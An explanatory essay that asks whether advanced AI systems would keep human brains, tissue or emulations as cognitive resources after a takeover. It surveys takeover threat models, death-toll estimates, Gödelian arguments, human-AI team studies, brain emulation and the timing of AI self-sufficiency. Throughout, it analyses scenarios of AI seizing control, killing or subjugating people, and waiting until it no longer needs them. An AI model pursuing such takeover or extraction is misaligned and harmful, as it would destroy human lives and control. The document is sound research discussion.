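# Would advanced AI keep human brains as cognitive resources after a takeover?

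## What keeping humans as cognitive resources would mean

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use *takeover* to mean an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and people can no longer reverse it. Many writers expect most or all people to die afterward, either as a by-product of industrial growth or because they might one day threaten the machines. Others have suggested that human brains might do some mental work better, or with fewer resources, than anything else available, which would give the machines a practical reason to keep some brains alive.

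*Retention* means that, after a takeover, the machines keep people, isolated brains or living human brain tissue because these do useful mental work. Sparing people out of fondness, or keeping them only for manual labor, would not count as retention.

### What the machines might keep

In the most familiar version, whole people think for the machines. They might be captives, or they might be free, with the machines paying them for research or judgement and otherwise leaving them alone. Either way, they also have hands, bodies that need food and housing, and opinions about who should be in charge.

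An isolated brain is one that the machines keep alive without most or all of its body, with electronic connections in place of senses and muscles. This is hypothetical, and nobody has solved the problem of keeping such a brain alive. If it worked, the machines would not have to maintain a whole body, and the person would lose most ways of causing trouble.

Retention could also involve living neurons grown outside a body, either flat on a chip or as a small three-dimensional clump called an organoid. Small cultures like these already exist. If machines one day filled warehouses with them and their output was useful, that would be retention, even if every human were dead. So an argument for retention is not automatically an argument for human survival, or vice versa.

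The definition excludes brain scans and emulations. An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan. It might think exactly as the original did, but once the machines have the file, they can run and copy it on their own hardware without keeping anything alive. An emulation is therefore a *substitute*, meaning anything that could do the same mental work instead, and a good enough scan could remove the machines' only reason for keeping the person.

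### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines will look after people because they need them is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because their "existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would build, fuel and repair the machines, and turn old ones into new ones. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that people could be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the bumblebee is part of the clover's.

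Almost everything on Butler's list is manual work. His claim that machines would depend on people is broader than a claim that they would want people's thoughts. He thought people would stay indispensable only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noticed that people had an interest in helping them do so. He found none of this comforting, since the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines farm people for bioelectric energy. The popular story that an early script had them using human brains as processors is not firmly documented.

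In 2012, while writing a survey of proposed responses to AI risk, Kaj Sotala asked readers of an online forum for examples of the claim that AI is no great danger because AIs will always need something humans have. He called this category "They Will Need Us". He was certain he had heard the claim often, but he had only two written sources, one of them by Butler. A reader objected that citing a source from 1863 made the position look like a straw man, and asked to hear of any better examples. Other readers suggested science fiction, the respect machines might feel for their makers, and the possibility that AIs would study human history to learn what aliens might be like.

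Sotala asked for arguments that destroying people would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He already had enough arguments that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. Later discussions often blur this distinction, but a trading partner doesn't have to be irreplaceable. It can be worse at every task and still be worth dealing with if the stronger party has better uses for its own time. But if the stronger party is free to take the weaker one's resources and build a better partner, the weaker one has some protection only if it does a job that nothing else can do.

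Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in a physics journal in 2015. In the journal version, they reviewed the arguments for doing nothing about AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems at or above the human level across many domains). The headings there cover the views that AGI is too distant, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter, but do not include "They Will Need Us". Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that the trade argument assumes the machines would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and deal with a better partner instead.

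In that part of the survey, the closest thing to an argument that AI would keep human minds comes from Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist. He holds that the distributed intelligence of many minds always outmatches any individual intelligence, so superintelligence will come from integrating everybody on Earth into a "global brain", with human minds as working parts. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that AGIs could spread across the same network, and might become the majority of the global brain and act against the wishes of the rest. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. Even if many minds beat one, Heylighen would still have to show that those minds must be human, since minds that can copy themselves are an obvious way to get many.

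The missing heading suggests that few people had argued the irreplaceability claim carefully in print, though it doesn't disprove the claim. This lack of careful argument is one reason to set out exactly what it would take for the claim to be true.

### The retention condition

The machines keep people for their thinking only if

V − U − R > V′ − U′ − R′

where V is the value of the mental work that people do, U is their upkeep and R is the risk they pose. The terms on the right are the same quantities for the best substitute.

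Value is how much something serves the machines' own goals, so a great novel has no value if the machines have no use for novels. Upkeep is the food, land, energy, care and supervision needed to keep a person or a piece of tissue working. Risk is the chance that people sabotage something, escape or build a rival AI, multiplied by the damage if they do. The substitute may carry risk too, because a newly built AI system could turn out to have goals of its own. All six terms must cover the same period and use the same unit.

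Moving the terms around makes the demand on people easier to see:

V − V′ > (U − U′) + (R − R′)

For people to be worth keeping over a substitute, their advantage in the work itself must exceed their extra upkeep and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that human work is worth 10, with upkeep of 4 and risk of 1, for a net value of 5. A substitute whose work is worth only 8, with upkeep of 1 and no risk, has a net value of 7, so it would be the better choice even though people do the work better. Showing that human minds can do something better than machines therefore establishes that V is larger than V′, but not that people would be worth keeping. If people are irreplaceable in Sotala's sense, nothing else can do the work at all, so the right-hand side drops to zero and people need only be worth more than their own upkeep and risk.

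The condition can also hold for some people and fail for others. If the machines had a use for a thousand mathematicians, one more might add almost nothing to V but need as much food as any of the others. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail, because V′ rises whenever the machines improve their substitutes for humans. Butler's time limit was a claim that the condition would eventually stop holding.

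The comparison assumes that people and the substitute compete for the same resources, so that keeping one means giving up the other. If there were enough for both, the machines could run the substitute and keep people too, as long as what people produced was worth more than their upkeep, the risk they posed and their *opportunity cost* combined. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the resources people consume.

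In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would use the energy in the biosphere and the matter in human bodies, and that a sufficiently capable one could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner than the person was. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied that these quantities of energy and matter are minute. He guessed that killing humanity would increase the resources an AI could eventually command by one part in a trillion to one part in a billion.

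Both points can be true, and together they count against the machines keeping humans. If usefulness is their only motive, the machines would choose the more useful way to spend the resources, even if the difference were one part in a billion. The fact that humans need few resources helps them only if the machines have some other motive for keeping them, which could outweigh that small loss.

### Other reasons for sparing people

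Most of the optimism about surviving a takeover comes from several such motives. One is that the AI might care slightly about people. Christiano pointed out that human societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many odd goals, such as respecting gods that most people doubt exist or treating fictional characters well. He saw no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to have no such leanings. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives reflection and growing capability, is almost as hard as fully solving the problem of giving it good values.

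AIs might keep humans alive, or store records of them, to trade with aliens they could meet later. Some writers also suggest *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Soares grants that an AI might save human brain-states to sell to aliens, but he does not count that as letting people live.

Law and habit might also protect people. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that law-abiding AIs might let humanity retire on its savings, just as the young let retired people keep their wealth although they could band together and take it. Machines might also like having people around. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Soares similarly observes that some horses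 survive because people are fond of them. Pets need not be useful, so machines could keep people for company even if the retention condition were not met.

The best-known estimates of mass death after a takeover depend on these motives. They come from a 2023 comment under Soares's post, almost certainly by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who called them extremely rough. Given a takeover, he put a 50% chance on the AI killing more than 99% of people and, if it did that, a two-thirds chance on it killing everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later revised the risk of mass death down, to perhaps 40% for more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. His reasons for hope were ordinary and acausal trade, and the likelihood that AIs would be slightly cooperative or nice.

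Greenblatt gives more detail in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. His definition of takeover is a little narrower than the one above, since it excludes power that AIs gain through deals with humans which they largely honour. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will ultimately reach. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. Fighting during the takeover would add to the deaths.

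He writes that everyone would die without such motives, which in effect gives no weight to the possibility that people would survive because their thinking is valuable. The notes mention human usefulness once, in a remark that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period.

Others consider the same motives but give grimmer estimates. One reader of the notes put the chance of the AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back. His expected death toll given a takeover is around 89%. These are all personal guesses (Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort"), and they differ because people disagree about conflict and about what AIs would care about. Nobody in this exchange estimated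 V, so none of the figures measures how likely retention is.

### Power, need and welfare

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that we can't infer what will happen to people just from the fact that AIs have power. He distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to get things done, from *power-over*, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. The usual argument that AIs will seek power concerns power-to, since money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients benefit too. To conclude that powerful AIs would leave people powerless, we need further premises about how the AIs acquire their power and what they do with it.

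Bales gives two reasons why AIs might want power over people in particular. They could use human labour, intellectual as well as physical, and they could stop people from shutting them down or building a competitor. These reasons correspond to V and R in the retention condition. Labour is a reason to keep people, but AIs could deal with the threat by either controlling people or removing them, though Bales sets extinction aside.

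He also notes that both reasons may weaken as AIs get stronger. Weak AIs could not control people, while very strong ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Only AIs in between, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, would be strong enough to take control and still want the work. He leaves open whether the zone exists, but it might if AIs were strong in the skills that win power and weak in some others. Even then, Bales notes, AIs in the zone might use other AIs' labour instead of human labour, which is the problem of the substitute again.

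But if people are inside the zone and the machines do need them, how well they live depends on how the machines get them to work. Bales thinks an AI that grew rich and hired people might leave their daily lives much as they were, or improve them, and that trade can take fewer resources than force when the other side can retaliate. After a takeover in the sense used here, people could do little to retaliate. Bales also thinks that AIs whose goals span long periods and large scales, so that more is always better, might try to extract as much work from people as possible and treat even minor interference as a threat.

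The retention condition supports the same conclusion. Machines that keep people for their thinking can raise V − U − R by getting more work out of them, reducing their upkeep, or making them safer to hold. The machines would have a reason to preserve comfort and liberty where these improved the work, as they might for a mathematician. Otherwise, they would have a reason to cut both, since comfort and liberty would only add upkeep or risk. People need cattle, and keep over a billion of them on these terms. Taken far enough, such cuts would leave only an isolated brain, which needs no housing and cannot escape.

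## Which mental tasks might still need people

The retention condition depends on V, the value of the mental work people do, so anyone arguing for keeping people has to say what that work is. The usual suggestions are mathematical insight, creativity and a different point of view. Some writers add that people are worth studying even if they never produce anything useful. Each suggestion raises the questions of whether a machine could do the same work and, if not, whether it would take a living brain or just a record of one (its writings, a scan, an emulation).

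### Mathematical insight

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the best-known argument that minds can do something no computer ever will. He based it on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, each of which has a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, so that a computer could check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any formal system that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the statement, it would have proved a falsehood. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so the statement is true. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence.

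Lucas held that every computer is a physical version of some formal system. So any consistent computer that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, while a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that no computer can do everything a mind can. Adding the missing sentence to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that a routine for adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because some finite rule must govern the routine, and a person can apply Gödel's method to that too.

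The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already objected when Lucas tried the argument on him. Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove that conditional itself. A person does better than the system only if they also know that the system is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to think they would. Rucker (2020) still calls Putnam's 1960 version the best counterargument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

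Lucas never accepted this. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), he imagines asking anyone who claims to have a computer model of a mind whether the model is consistent. If it isn't, it can prove anything, including that 0 = 1, and no real mind is like that. People do contradict themselves, but he thinks these are slips that they correct when they notice them. If the model's owner vouches for its consistency, Lucas argues, we know that it is consistent and so that its Gödel sentence is true, although the model can't prove it.

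But this argument only defeats someone who names a particular system and vouches for its consistency. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that a person could believe the human mind is equivalent to some formal system without knowing which one. They could also have good evidence, but not mathematical certainty, that a particular system is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system describing a human mind might be so complicated that no human could work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

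Raatikainen also shows that for Lucas's general claim to hold, people would have to be able to settle problems such as Goldbach's conjecture by inspection. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and even a very weak system of arithmetic can confirm this by calculation. Adding the conjecture to that system as an axiom therefore produces a system that is consistent if the conjecture is true and inconsistent if it is false. Anyone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could then tell whether the conjecture was true. The same method works for any claim that all whole numbers have some property that a computer can check.

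Machines would have an excellent reason to keep people who could do this, but there is no sign that anyone can. People can be confident that familiar systems such as elementary arithmetic are consistent, but machines can establish this too. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936 using a principle from outside the system, and a machine could follow the same proof. The version of Lucas's claim that would make people valuable is therefore not credible, and the version he can best defend would give machines very little they could use. Lucas more or less agreed that this ability had little value. He called the question that defeats the machine "niggling, even trivial", because he wanted to show that minds are different from machines, not superior to them.

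If Lucas were right, though, a record would not be enough. An emulation is a program, so it would have the same limitation as any other program, and only a real mind would do. But Lucas also allowed that people might one day create a mind by building a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays", which he would not have called a machine. An advanced AI could build such a mind and use it instead of a person.

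### Creativity

Lucas thought his argument left room for creativity. In elementary arithmetic, we could treat the Gödel sentence as true or as false without contradicting the axioms, but only one choice fits what we mean by the whole numbers. He concluded that a choice can be reasonable without following from a rule. His examples in the 2003 paper are Titian, Bach and Shakespeare, whose later work departed from their earlier styles in ways nobody could have derived in advance, but which seem right afterward. So he rejected the idea that an artist's work is a fixed recipe plus random variation.

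This may be a fair description of great artists, but it doesn't establish that only brains can work this way. Nobody writes rules of style into a modern neural network. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves, and its makers usually can't say what rules of style it follows, if any. The network still executes instructions at the lowest level, but neurons also follow the laws of chemistry. Lucas himself admitted that his argument doesn't make ordinary, uninspired human life any more inspired.

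The machines would also have to want what human creativity produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) points out that even an AI with one narrow goal would study physics, because physics helps with almost anything. It might have no interest in art, which in people may come largely from the drive to impress others, or in music, which may be a by-product of how our brains work. A machine like that would value creativity in science and engineering. But ideas in these fields can often be tested, so a machine could generate a great many and keep the ones that work. People may have better hunches about where to look, which would save some searching, but only as long as the machines' own hunches are worse.

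Machines that enjoyed human music would have a better reason to keep composers. They could copy all the existing music, so they would need composers only for new work. Even then, an emulated composer would do as well as a living one.

### A different point of view

A person could be worse than a machine at every task and still be useful for making different mistakes. Suppose that a machine and a person both estimate some quantity, and that their errors are independent and not biased in either direction. Let m be the machine's average squared error and h the person's. If we give each estimate the best possible weight, the combined estimate has an average squared error of

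mh / (m + h)

The combined squared error is smaller than the machine's own by the fraction m / (m + h). If the two are equally good, combining them halves the squared error. If the person's typical error is ten times the machine's, h is a hundred times m, and the improvement is about 1%. If it is a thousand times the machine's, the improvement is about one part in a million. A person whose errors are independent always reduces the error, but the reduction soon becomes tiny as the machine gets more accurate, while the person still needs the same amount of food.

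The argument also depends on the machines having no other source of independent errors. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, reject this premise in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would benefit from diverse advice. But they reply that it could design a wide range of AI minds, which could be far more diverse than people and use much less energy.

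The page gives no energy figures, and the answer depends on the hardware. The point about diversity is stronger. Human brains share a basic plan and grow from nearly identical genomes. A designer could give its advisers different architectures, training, memories and senses, then keep the ones whose errors proved independent.

Still, diverse minds are hard to design if all the designers are alike. AI systems trained on similar data by similar methods tend to make similar mistakes, so machines descended from one model could all share a blind spot. Minds built to think differently might also have different goals, which would add to the substitute's risk (R′ in the retention condition). Human minds have a separate origin, which might justify keeping a small panel of people, though not billions, as an outside check until the machines learned to create minds from scratch without passing on their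 own habits.

### What human and AI teams have shown

Chess was an early test of whether people could add something to a stronger machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. For about ten years afterward, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won an online tournament for such teams, beating grandmasters who also used programs. Knowing when to trust which program seemed to matter more than being good at chess. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner no longer adds anything.

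For other tasks, the broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

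| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

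AI usually helped people, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Creating content may be an exception. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts, but they had only 34 comparisons involving content creation, and the average gain could be due to chance. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the type of task and the gap in ability between the person and the AI explained only some of the variation.

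In one set of experiments, adding people lowered an AI's accuracy on a task they were worse at than the AI, and raised it on a task they were better at. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people alone reached 81%, and people and the AI together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

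People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so some of the loss comes from people overruling a better adviser. Machines in control after a takeover could ask for a human opinion and ignore it whenever they liked, so we can't conclude from the −0.54 that human advice would be worthless to them. A fairer test would give each part of a task to whichever side did it better. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their average effect was +0.22, which was not statistically significant.

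Medical trials support the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. Graders who didn't know which group had written an answer marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

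The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% over three runs, and Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30). The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a program that did much better than they did. But GPT-4 also had human help, since the researchers had refined its instructions, and someone had already questioned and examined each patient, ordered the first tests and written up the results.

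Physicians gained more from GPT-4 in a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), in which 92 of them answered questions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

These results are about a model from 2023, and the experiments in the meta-analysis used even older systems. They show that a person plus a machine doesn't always beat the machine alone, but they aren't direct evidence about minds far beyond ours, since none of the tests involved one. Chess comes closest, because the programs are now far stronger than any human and people no longer add anything to their play. But both players in chess can see the whole board, so the human has no private information.

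Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, because they needed a score for each side alone. That excludes some of the cases in which people would matter most, such as a physician who can feel a lump that the AI can't detect. The team studies mostly test reasoning from information that both sides have. They provide much less evidence about the value of people as a source of information the AI lacks, or as the subject the AI is studying.

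### People as something to study

An advanced AI might value people for what it could learn from them, even if they never solved a problem for it. This stretches the meaning of mental work, but the AI would still be keeping brains because of what happens inside them.

*AI Needs Us?*, an essay cross-posted from Tom Dekan's website, argues for this at length. Dekan assumes that a superintelligence would want to know as much as possible. He says any model it makes of humanity will leave something out, as a map always does, and he doubts that the AI could ever fill in what is missing.

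One of Dekan's reasons draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results. He suggests that a human life may be more like the coin tosses, so that no description shorter than the life itself would capture it.

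Dekan also relies on *computational irreducibility*, a term from the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without tracing each orbit. The weather and some cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs, seem to have no such shortcut, and he thinks human society has none either.

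Small differences make prediction harder still. Dekan cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires including the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting its 56th requires including every particle in the universe. Dekan concludes that if an AI can neither compress people nor predict them, it will have to keep people and observe them.

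All of this could be true of people without making them irreplaceable, because an irreducible process has to run but doesn't have to run on its original hardware. If a calculation takes a billion steps with no shortcut, any suitable computer can go through the same steps and get the same answer. Irreducibility would stop the machines from replacing a person with a formula, but not from running an emulation of that person.

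Berry's calculation suggests that an emulation would soon diverge from the original person, since no scan could capture every particle. But a small change in circumstances, such as slightly colder coffee, would also have changed the original's day. An accurate emulation would still do the kinds of things the person might have done, which is what the machines would need to understand people. They would need the original only to find out what that particular living person does next.

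Being hard to predict also doesn't make something worth knowing about. Radio static is about as hard to compress as data can be, and hardly anyone collects it. One reader of Dekan's essay objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted unlimited knowledge would have to build ever larger computers, perhaps out of people's atoms. Dekan replied that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects like humanity to simple ones like pi. But a reader pointed out in another comment that existing things were not designed to be interesting. A superintelligence that wanted complexity could create something more rewarding to study.

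Dekan's best reply is that an unexpected invention or cultural change could upset the predictions of an approximate model of people, though he accepts that such a model would do for routine purposes. This gives an AI a reason to watch people for as long as they can affect the world, but not to preserve their ability to affect it. The AI might instead prefer to prevent such surprises.

He also borrows a problem from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. A simulation detailed enough to give accurate answers about people might contain conscious beings, and switching it off would then amount to killing them. A machine that cared about this might avoid running such simulations. But it would presumably also object to killing the original humans, so they would survive because of its moral concern rather than their usefulness.

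The argument is stronger when the machines have a specific use for the information. If they expect to meet aliens, or AIs that aliens built, they might want to know how evolution produces intelligent species, what such species value and what kinds of machines they make. Humans are the only known species that has built advanced technology. A mind designed by the machines would be weaker evidence, because it would partly reflect their choices. One commenter on Dekan's essay argues that the machines would simulate other civilizations for this reason, and would need some real humans to check the simulations against.

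This is the best candidate, but it doesn't require many people. All humans belong to one species with one history, so studying the first few thousand would reveal most of what people in general are like, and each additional person would add less. Genomes, fossils, other animals, libraries and the internet would hold much of the evidence anyway. People also know a good deal that nobody has written down, including practical skills, but the machines could record or learn much of this over time.

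Living people add the ability to respond to new questions and situations. The same commenter imagines real people living on a real planet under a partly fake sky. Such an experiment could run for a long time, but nobody should want to be in it, especially if its purpose were to find out how civilizations behave when frightened or at war. The commenter also expects that once machines had successfully checked their simulations, they would have no further use for people.

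### Scanning and emulation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed the value of brains in one sentence of *Superintelligence* (2014). Describing a takeover scenario, he writes that if human brains contain information relevant to the AI's goals, it could take them apart, scan them and store the data in a more efficient and secure form. A stored scan would be enough for an archive, but the AI would have to turn it into an emulation and run it to get new thoughts.

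With present methods, emulating a brain would begin with a dead, chemically preserved one. A machine would cut the tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron and synapse (a junction through which neurons signal to each other) to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Researchers would still have to work out how each neuron behaves, how strong each synapse is and how experience changes it. The emulation would also need a body, or simulated signals in place of one.

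Mapping is well ahead of the rest. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers at Harvard and Google mapped roughly a cubic millimetre of one, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, the images of a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up around 1.7 million petabytes, not counting any data needed to simulate it.

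A wiring diagram can already predict some behaviour. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly's brain by treating every neuron as the same simple device, and correctly predicted which neurons would respond to taste and set off feeding. But the model did not learn, and nobody claimed it had the original fly's memories. Almost 40 years after the worm's wiring was published, researchers still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly its neurons affect each other. At the start of 2026, nobody had emulated the brain of a mouse or a person.

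The machines might progress much faster than human scientists have. They also wouldn't have to keep people alive while they worked on the problem. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to a company that had preserved a whole pig brain so well that its connections were still visible under an electron microscope. The process is fatal, and no one has proven that it keeps everything that makes up a mind. But machines could preserve many brains this way, store them using few resources, and learn to read them later.

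If emulation does work, it leaves the original with very little to offer. A perfect emulation of a mathematician does the same mathematics, so V = V′, and the retention condition becomes

(U − U′) + (R − R′) < 0

The machines would then keep the mathematician only if she were cheaper or safer than her own emulation. Even this overstates her chances, because V′ would probably be higher. The machines could run a thousand copies of the world's best mathematician and none of the others. They could speed the copies up, if they had the hardware, and restart them from a saved state whenever they got tired or stopped cooperating. An emulation on an isolated computer would also have fewer ways to cause trouble than a person who can act physically.

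An AI might still keep a living person rather than an emulation of her brain, because a brain uses little power and an emulation might use a great deal. It might also keep her if Lucas was right that no program can do everything a mind does, or if emulations kept going wrong in ways that machines could detect only by comparing them with living people. That comparison would need relatively few people, and only until the emulations were reliable.

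A preserved brain keeps its information, but it can't answer questions until emulation works. Machines that needed a person's thinking before then would have to keep that person alive.

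## Machines' temporary dependence on people, and people as a backup

Machines that took control early would also need living people for more basic work, such as keeping power stations running. AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity that people supply. If the machines killed everyone while they still depended on this work, they would soon stop running.

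### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour, mental or physical. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her test is whether the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

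To pass this test, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, buildings and chips that kept them running. To grow, they could at first make their programs smaller, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need more hardware and electricity, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers and building new power plants. They would also have to survive shortages, pollution from their own industry, and geomagnetic storms, which begin with eruptions on the sun and can damage power grids.

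The date of self-sufficiency matters because machines couldn't kill everyone and keep running before then. They might kill everyone sooner by mistake, or because their goal didn't require them to keep running, but machines with long-term plans would have to wait. Takeover could come earlier. Cotra says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The machines would then need some people alive between takeover and self-sufficiency, though there would be no such period if self-sufficiency came first.

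The milestone also depends on what people have let the machines run. An AI might know how to operate every power plant on Earth, but if people were still running the plants when everyone died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to take over before the power failed. Cotra thinks, however, that AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work, and that obstacles such as regulation would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

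### How long machines would need people

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient in the magazine *Asterisk*. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median guess is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

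Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks current humanoid robots are far behind the human body, especially the hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. He worries even more about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades and heals when cut. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

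Cotra suspects that robots' software is worse than their hardware. She says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make them useful. If production then doubled every year, we could extend the trend to estimate when there would be enough robots. She also thinks a very capable AI might skip this kind of robot by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, but thinks it might take them decades.

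Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of robots that already work. He visited a company with sidewalk delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they weren't, although he doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. Self-driving taxis have also spread slowly, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. But Lee blames some of these delays on thin profit margins and regulators, and machines that had taken over wouldn't need profits or regulatory approval. They would still have to build factories and repair broken robots. Lee's 50-year estimate is therefore a better guide to progress in a world that people still run than to how long machines would need after a takeover.

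They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that had read every textbook could have the same trouble.

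Cotra answers that companies may already have trained AI systems to do these jobs, because automating them would be profitable, and that an AI that learns quickly could work out the rest through trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be so large, since factories have probably already automated most routine work. But he agrees that building more chip factories would be very profitable, and Cotra argues that this will push companies to automate the jobs that limit how many they can build.

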